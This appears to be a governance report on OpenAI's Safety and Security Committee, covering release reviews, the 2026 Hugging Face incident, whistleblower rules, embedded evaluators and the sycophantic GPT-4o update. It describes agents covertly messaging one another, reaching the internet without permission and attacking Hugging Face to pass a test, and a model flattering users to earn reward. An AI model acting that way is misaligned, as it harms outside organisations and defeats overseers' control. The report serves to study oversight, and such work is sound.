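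Staff first test what a model can do. For cybersecurity tests, they switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure the most the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders from across the company. The group assesses models' capabilities and whether safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Senior managers brief the Safety and Security Committee on major releases, and the committee can accept their case, ask for more evidence, require changes or halt the release.

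OpenAI's Astra model family shows the early part of this process. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its tests could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its framework therefore required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI also told the US government of its plans. Neither article describes what the committee did.

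The committee reviews a model last and depends heavily on the people who handle the earlier steps. Its members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own. As an observer on the company's board, Kolter receives its safety papers, but no information that managers have not given the board.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may also see the Foundation's role as smaller than the memorandum describes. When lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* asked him whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about researchers, so this isn't necessarily a full account of his views. Still, the Foundation's main legal responsibility for the company is to check whether it is operating safely, which also requires staff.

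### Two requests for delay

Kolter has given the only detailed public account of how the committee uses its power. In the November 2025 interview, he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. On 12 May 2026, under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's questions or its requests for data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback.

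His testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. But he didn't name the models or say what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. A two-week delay to a minor model and a three-month delay to OpenAI's main product would both fit what he said. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that it has not yet asked for anything they were unwilling to do.

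*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI company publicly identify who can stop a dangerous system, excluding people who can only recommend stopping or request a delay. The memorandum meets that standard for OpenAI by letting its committee require a halt. But both times Kolter spoke publicly, he described the committee making requests, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what would have happened if executives had refused.

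Rosenbacke and colleagues want the answer to include a named decision-maker, a date, a number that someone else can check, and a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested. OpenAI has supplied a name and a number, and the number became public only because Musk sued. Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that the most useful figure is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before a stop was needed. Kolter's many smaller delays belong in that count, and OpenAI could publish the total without revealing anything sensitive about its models.

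### The Hugging Face incident

The committee's main role is to review finished models, but the most serious recorded failure of OpenAI's safety controls happened during testing. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both dated 26 August.

During training in May 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart began leaving each other messages on an internal software service. Some used the service to reach the internet without permission. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test rebuilt this channel and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, in search of material that would help them pass. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack. METR,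 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the study with Redwood Research, another research organisation.

The table counts the days from 26 May, because OpenAI dates its staff's first sighting only to around then.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous entry | Did anyone tell the committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | | Not known |
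| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | About 32 | Not known |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service | 8 | Not known |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity testing | 2 | Not known |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | 4 | No; OpenAI had not noticed |
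| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | 8 | Not known |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack | 2 | Yes, by about this date |

The disclosure came about 56 days after the first sighting, 24 days after the warning of 27 June and 14 days after testing resumed. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer wondering whether its own data was safe, and made the connection only on 20 July.

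The earliest public sign of the committee's involvement is the disclosure notice of 21 July, in which OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was reviewing the incident with the committee's oversight. OpenAI has since updated the notice, so even that date is approximate. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, and it has asked OpenAI to explain. The missing record does not prove that the committee knew nothing, but in late May it most likely did not know, because OpenAI admits that even the leaders handling the outage in July did not see the significance of the agents' messages.

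The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a harsher view in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He concludes that an OpenAI team saw the messages more than once and decided against stopping work or telling anyone more senior. OpenAI's reports confirm that the team saw the messages and didn't pass this on, but they don't show that anyone consciously decided to keep quiet. The record would look the same if the team had thought the messages were just a curiosity.

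The events of 27 June are harder to excuse. According to the technical report, the responders traced the alert to the cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the internal service as a message board and a route into OpenAI's network, but still advised that the test could continue. When the service failed seven days later, the leaders managing the response did not realize the message board existed, because what OpenAI's staff had already discovered had not reached them.

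Restarting the tests on 7 July probably mattered more than letting the June run continue, because the attack on Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI launched after the restart. Before the restart, OpenAI had removed exposed passwords, blocked the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. These were sensible software repairs, but they left open whether it was safe to run the same kind of agents again when they had just shown that they would attack the company's systems to finish a task. Agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

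OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. In the technical report, the company writes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" with hindsight. In the companion post, published the same day, it writes "should" instead of "could". OpenAI also admits that its monitors, which read AI models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. It estimates that they would otherwise have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

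Senator Josh Hawley called the decision to continue testing "reckless" in a letter to Altman on 9 September, when his Senate subcommittee opened an inquiry, Reuters reported. He demanded documents by 1 October. If OpenAI's account is right, "reckless" is too strong for the on-call staff, who seem not to have understood what they were seeing. The word would better describe the company, which ran highly capable agents with reduced safeguards and had no clear rule about who should be told when they misbehaved.

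METR and Redwood sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days in total to conduct an outside review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it examined dated from 7 July or later. The review's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. METR can therefore explain what the agents did, but not why staff let the tests continue or whom they told.

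### Would the committee have made a difference?

The committee's authority probably covers the restart. The September 2024 resolution, as the memorandum quotes it, covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", and testing is part of development. If OpenAI had asked on 6 July whether to resume, the committee could have refused. Nakasone once led US Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare organisation, and Kolter is a professor of machine learning, so they might have asked why the agents had been writing to one another.

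Asking the committee might not have changed the result. It would have relied on the security team, which at that point would have described an outage and a flaw it had already fixed. Part-time directors can't follow every test a company of OpenAI's size runs, and a committee that approved each one would soon do so by habit.

A better arrangement would list a few events that staff must report to the committee immediately, even if they think the problem is under control. Obvious examples are agents gaining administrator rights over an internal system and any unauthorised contact with the internet. The committee would then have heard about the problem by 5 July at the latest, and perhaps in late May, and could have required its own approval before any test restarted. The rule would cause some false alarms and occasionally lose a week of research.

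OpenAI's new plan improves incident response below board level. When its monitors raise a severe alert, they page staff at any hour, and the staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders had no such default on 27 June. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. The company describes the committee's role only as "independent Board-level oversight". Its outline doesn't yet specify when the committee must be told of an incident, and the committee can't start overseeing the response until then.

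The incident also exposed a limit of the mission-only duty, which binds directors. An on-call team made the decision on 27 June, and OpenAI has not named anyone who approved the restart. Those employees may well have had safety in mind, but they had no instruction to stop when they saw an odd result. A duty owed by directors has little effect on employees working a night shift unless managers turn it into rules.

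### Pauses and frameworks after the incident

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it on 25 July, four days after its disclosure. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for success, on the latest models it planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Toner saw the pause as a positive sign. She argued that slowing down need not mean a fixed delay, as long as laboratories allow enough time to meet reasonable safety standards.

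The pause was short. On 26 August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company checked its safeguards. According to Not For Private Gain, it restarted the run on 28 August. About four weeks later OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after finding that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

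On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was nearly ready for release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which is useful to customers but was also part of what had gone wrong in July. NPR attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

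The September decision is the best public example of OpenAI's release process working. Staff measured a specific fault, and the company gave up a launch the day before its annual developer conference. Public attention made this easier, since politicians were already demanding answers and Altman was due to speak at the conference. He had announced on 12 September that OpenAI would put off going public until 2027, citing safety, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Managers under less scrutiny might have tolerated the same fault. The published accounts credit managers and researchers but leave the committee's role unclear.

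OpenAI also had to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It had last updated the framework in April 2025 and had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. By August 2026 the framework still didn't mention that the Foundation and the company were separate corporations, or that the committee could stop a deployment. More importantly, it set no safeguards for models with critical capabilities. OpenAI had planned to add those safeguards before any model reached that level.

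Astra was built before OpenAI had finished the framework. On 18 August the company announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework to include them. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising protections for a model it had already built, when a framework is meant to settle them beforehand. The criticism is fair, although the finished part of the framework did work as intended by requiring the company to slow down. The campaigners had seen no updated version when they wrote in early September.

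In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and with the European Union's code of practice. Unlike the first document, this one has legal force, and OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks it. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the new one weaker in several places.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
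|---|---|---|
| Stopping development at critical capability | Required | Absent |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI commits to working with them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges risks, thresholds and safeguards | No such assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

The difference over internal models matters most here. OpenAI was using the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack only for research, so the framework that carries penalties would largely not have covered it. Companies have an ordinary legal reason to write such a document narrowly, since they can be fined for breaking the promises in it. As a result, OpenAI can most easily change or ignore its stronger commitments. California's lawsuit over the incident is based instead on the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

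The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The newspaper said that responsibility had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate leaders for biological and cyber risks, as part of streamlining before a share sale, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the leaders for each risk reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

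The two sides agree on who does the work and disagree mainly on whether those people are still a team. The practical concern for the committee is whether anyone sees all of a model's risks together. Constantin wrote that no single team did anymore. OpenAI points to Jain, who took over after Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, left in the summer. The committee would do well to hear from the separate risk leaders directly, so that it doesn't depend on one executive's summary.

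### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of past tests and identified three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Another company supplied the test environment. Anthropic published its first findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Four cases among so many records suggest that the behaviour is rare, but Anthropic's monitoring had apparently missed them at the time.

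OpenAI's incident was far larger, and campaigners at Not For Private Gain call it arguably the most serious known incident. Meta has also reported agents escaping from tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during its cyber tests. Google DeepMind is not on Axios' list of companies with similar incidents, either because it has had none or possibly because it has not looked as hard for them.

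Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the company's directors had less control over a release than OpenAI's committee has. The chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether a model was safe to deploy. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but the directors had no separate right of approval. The directors could still overrule or dismiss the chief executive, which a board will rarely do over one model.

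The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allowed general release of a model with a dangerous capability only after a corporate governance body, such as an internal council, had judged the safety case adequate. Members of such a council are less independent than outside directors, though they probably know more about the model. Alphabet's board, which the company's two founders can effectively replace, had no special role in the decision.

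Neither company's directors appear to have publicly described stopping a release. That is weak evidence that they never have, since OpenAI's committee also kept its two requests secret until a trial revealed them. Managers at all three companies have presumably delayed many models without announcing it. The companies differ in what outsiders can check. At OpenAI, a memorandum with a state official names the committee and its chair. At the other two, a company policy assigns the power to stop a release, and management can propose to rewrite that policy.

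On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow the improvement of its most capable models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unsettled. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each laboratory can slow only itself, so they begin with a smaller request. Anthropic already tells its models never to resist being shut down, and they ask who would make the decision to shut one down. A company could publish that person's name without waiting for its rivals.

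## Protecting employees and outside evaluators who report problems

Part-time directors see mainly what managers send them, so they depend on someone inside the company to speak up. The OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 did not pass this on. Problems can go unreported without any dishonesty, because each person who summarises a problem for the next level up decides how much to mention. The outside directors' case against Altman in 2023 came from two executives, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who bypassed him.

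An employee with bad news has five main channels.

| Channel | Who hears first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Management | The employee's own manager | The report may go no further |
| Confidential line | Usually legal or compliance staff | They work for the executives |
| Direct route to the board | One or more directors | The employee has gone over the chief executive's head |
| Regulator | A state or federal official | The law protects reports on only some subjects |
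| Press | A reporter, then everyone | The company can often dismiss the employee for breaking confidentiality |

Most reports should start with a manager. The other channels matter when the manager is the problem, or knows about the concern and has done nothing.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

People who have left a company can usually speak more freely because they have no job to lose. But until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, exposed the terms in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

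Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, he later wrote that the company had removed the clauses in May so that employees could "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so". The same month, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of a team working on the control of advanced AI. He then said publicly that his team had not received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. An enforceable exit agreement could have kept his complaint from the public, and perhaps from the directors.

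In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that barred criticism over risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. That last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let each employee judge when a trade secret should become public.

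### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 turned some of these requests into law in January 2026. It bars frontier developers (companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power) from punishing a "covered employee" for a protected disclosure, or using a contract or policy to prevent one.

A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition excludes contractors, outside evaluators and most of a company's staff, including a product designer who notices that a chatbot is harming teenagers. The designer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law.

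SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or who report that their company has violated SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information and must report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate it. The law does not protect disclosures to the press.

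An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an early order to stop it, and recover legal fees if they win. The employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who reports a problem monthly updates, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director the report accuses. This is probably the most useful provision for a board, because directors receive the reports even if managers would prefer to handle them alone. At OpenAI, though, "directors" in the law most naturally means the company's directors, not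 the Foundation's committee. Zico Kolter should see the reports as an observer on the company's board, but the committee would do well to request them itself.

The law sets a high threshold for danger. An engineer who saw agents using an odd message board in May 2026 would have struggled to argue that more than 50 lives were at stake. The law therefore best protects people who report a danger after it has become obvious, when directors have less time to act.

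### The petition and the October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. As with the 2023 staff letter, their number protected them, since no company can easily dismiss hundreds of researchers. But a petition can express only a general opinion. A report of a specific fault usually comes from the one or two people who know the details, whom a company can easily identify.

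By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then walked him out. According to posts quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he was told only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property.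 Wang said she was dismissed over access to an executive's email.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* explains that Wang had received access to the recruiting inbox and had asked the IT department to remove her access, which the department failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had shared material with other organisations after removing sensitive details, and had discussed the work with board members and senior executives. All three denied being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI models that are harder to monitor. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

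They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond the matters in the letter, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI gave no examples. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

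Much of the dispute is about OpenAI's rules. The researchers accept that they dealt closely with outsiders and that Wang opened the email, but they say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation. OpenAI calls those policies clear, and it could publish them without revealing anything about the three researchers. Employers have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and OpenAI may hold evidence that would justify the dismissals. But while it stays silent, other employees can't tell what conduct to avoid, and they may stop talking to outside evaluators altogether.

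SB 53 would probably help the three only in part. They appear, from their jobs, to have been covered employees, and Korbak's warnings to his managers might be protected if he reasonably believed they concerned a catastrophic risk. His conversations with METR would not be protected, because the law does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

The published replies to the letter came from management. In a memo on 7 October, the day before the letter became public, a research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. OpenAI's public statement does not mention the committee, and neither side's statements that week mentioned a reply from Kolter or his colleagues. The committee does not run the company's personnel department, but it could have its own lawyer read the investigation file and announce, without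 revealing private details, whether a safety disclosure played any part in the dismissals.

### Outside evaluators as a second channel

An outside evaluator can tell directors and the public things that an employee may be afraid to say. The company cannot fire an evaluator, but it can decline to invite one back.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much access matters to outside evaluators. OpenAI restricted the dates, agreed a list of seven questions, and let the researchers study the agents' records only in its offices. It first offered them two days, then invited them back twice. The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, most of them so long that they had to use AI tools to read them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they grasped some of the incident's most important features only on their last day,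 according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. They would have missed those features in the two days first offered.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It stood by its conclusions, but wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. Boards reading such reports should assume that the evaluator wants to be invited again.

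### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
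| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a longer study planned for 2027 |

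Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of how disputes work. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, Transluce can go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the complete findings, including anything redacted from the public version, so OpenAI cannot soften the report before its directors see it.

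Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of these internal models was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will publish a list of its access requests and OpenAI's answers, which may embarrass the company into granting reasonable requests.

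Apollo's terms restrict conversations with employees more tightly. OpenAI approves the employees whom Apollo's staff may speak to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rules make it hard for an employee to use Apollo as a confidential channel, because OpenAI would learn of the conversation before it properly began.

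Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise an overpromise that the company now wanted "to quietly walk back". Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Those are fair points about a pilot, but the programme is still not what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomed it as a first step but noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a director would most want an outsider to check.

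The assessors' independence also varies. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but Transluce takes no payment. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its assessment looks much like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects more broadly that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors have published largely support the objection.

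### Anthropic's commitment

Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same day as Altman's pledge (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Since October, six METR employees have had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

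Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

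Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom to publish than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also did not immediately offer METR the terms it eventually received. Earlier in October, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

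Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but it directly funds the work of the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government money should pay for such work in the long term, according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have called for evaluators who have no other significant business with the companies and whose pay does not depend on their findings. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

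Press accounts of METR's terms at Anthropic do not mention a route to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR can see and publish more at Anthropic than Transluce can at OpenAI, but Transluce has a written right to take a dispute to OpenAI's directors. A company could give an evaluator both the broader access and publication rights and a route to its board.

### Testing a channel

SB 53 requires large developers to let a report accusing an officer or director bypass that person, but it protects only covered employees. A director can test the internal channel by asking who opens the messages and who decides that person's pay. If the chief executive controls both, the board needs a second channel, preferably through an outside lawyer it has hired.

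Directors should read the original text of serious reports. Quarterly summaries can omit a great deal, and they come too late for an incident that unfolds in days, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Directors should also reply, even briefly, so that the sender knows the message arrived. The people who wrote the October letter had good reason to wonder whether theirs had.

Employees will judge a reporting channel more by what happened to the last person who used it than by any policy. Sutskever and Murati had both left OpenAI within a year of going to its directors, apparently by choice. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members, and he had lost his job by October 2026. OpenAI says his dismissal had nothing to do with raising concerns. A board that wants to know whether its staff believe such assurances could ask for a list of everyone who raised a serious concern in the past two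 years, find out how many still work there, and have someone independent of management call those who have left.

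## Overseeing harm to consumers

The four organisations that OpenAI allowed to assess its models in late 2026 are looking for deception and other misbehaviour by the models. None of them has the job of studying how ChatGPT affects its users. Unlike the Hugging Face incident, harm to users usually happens to one person at a time, over weeks or months, and a parent is often the first outsider to learn of it.

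When Iowa sued OpenAI in October 2026, its attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as telling Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Every maker of a mass-market product accepts some harm, though the remark sounds callous next to a child's death. The company's directors ought to know who there decides how much harm to accept.

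### Who has the job

OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general devotes one sentence to consumer harm. Paragraph 12, on "risks to teens and others", does not assign oversight of those risks to a committee. OpenAI Group's audit and risk committee could take it on, but an audit committee would tend to see a lawsuit as a cost to the company and might not look much further into the harm behind it.

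The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is better suited to overseeing harm to consumers, if "safety" in its unpublished terms includes mental health. None of its known members is a doctor, although the Foundation's board includes one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann.

Other companies are not much clearer about how their boards oversee consumer harm. Since 2018, the charter of Meta's audit and risk oversight committee has required directors to review how people could use the company's services to cause harm and what management is doing about it. Meta still reached a settlement over children's safety in 2026. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee oversees many risks, including privacy, security and human rights, but chatbot harm is not listed separately. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy involves its board and trust in releases, but the policy deals with catastrophic risks. Character.AI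 is privately held and need not publish a charter. Directors have a legal duty to see that the company obeys consumer protection law, even where a charter does not mention it.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the Foundation is responsible for setting OpenAI's safety mission and publishing the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, and that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. If both allegations are true, the Foundation's directors are responsible for rules that the chief executive applies, and the lawsuit may force OpenAI to explain how closely the directors supervise him.

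A board could pass a short resolution that makes one committee responsible for overseeing harm to users and names an executive who must report to that committee. The executive should not also be responsible for increasing ChatGPT's use.

### Testing before release: the April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from an explanation OpenAI published on 2 May.

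OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

Staff had run the usual automated tests and tried the new version on a small share of users, and both sets of results looked good. Some expert testers who used the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the testers had only their impression to weigh against the good results. The company went ahead because users liked the new version, and later called this the wrong decision. That November, The New York Times reported that people in the trial had also been more likely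 to come back each day, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to prefer the new version.

OpenAI has not said who approved the release, and its explanation does not mention a director or a board committee. The update probably never reached either, because managers brief the Safety and Security Committee on major releases, and OpenAI had expected this change to be so subtle that it barely announced it. The company treated the update as maintenance even though hundreds of millions of people used the product.

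Afterwards OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when the model's metrics were good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testers, and add an early trial stage for volunteers. These are the right changes, but managers wrote the new approval rule and can waive it, and OpenAI did not promise to tell directors when they waive it.

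Florida instead describes the flattery as a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes alleges in the state's suit that OpenAI concealed features that made ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" in order to maximise the time people spent on it, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. OpenAI's account of a training mistake is plausible, and its quick withdrawal of the update counts in its favour. Still, a company that rewards a model for pleasing people, and checks whether they return, should expect some flattery even if nobody planned it.

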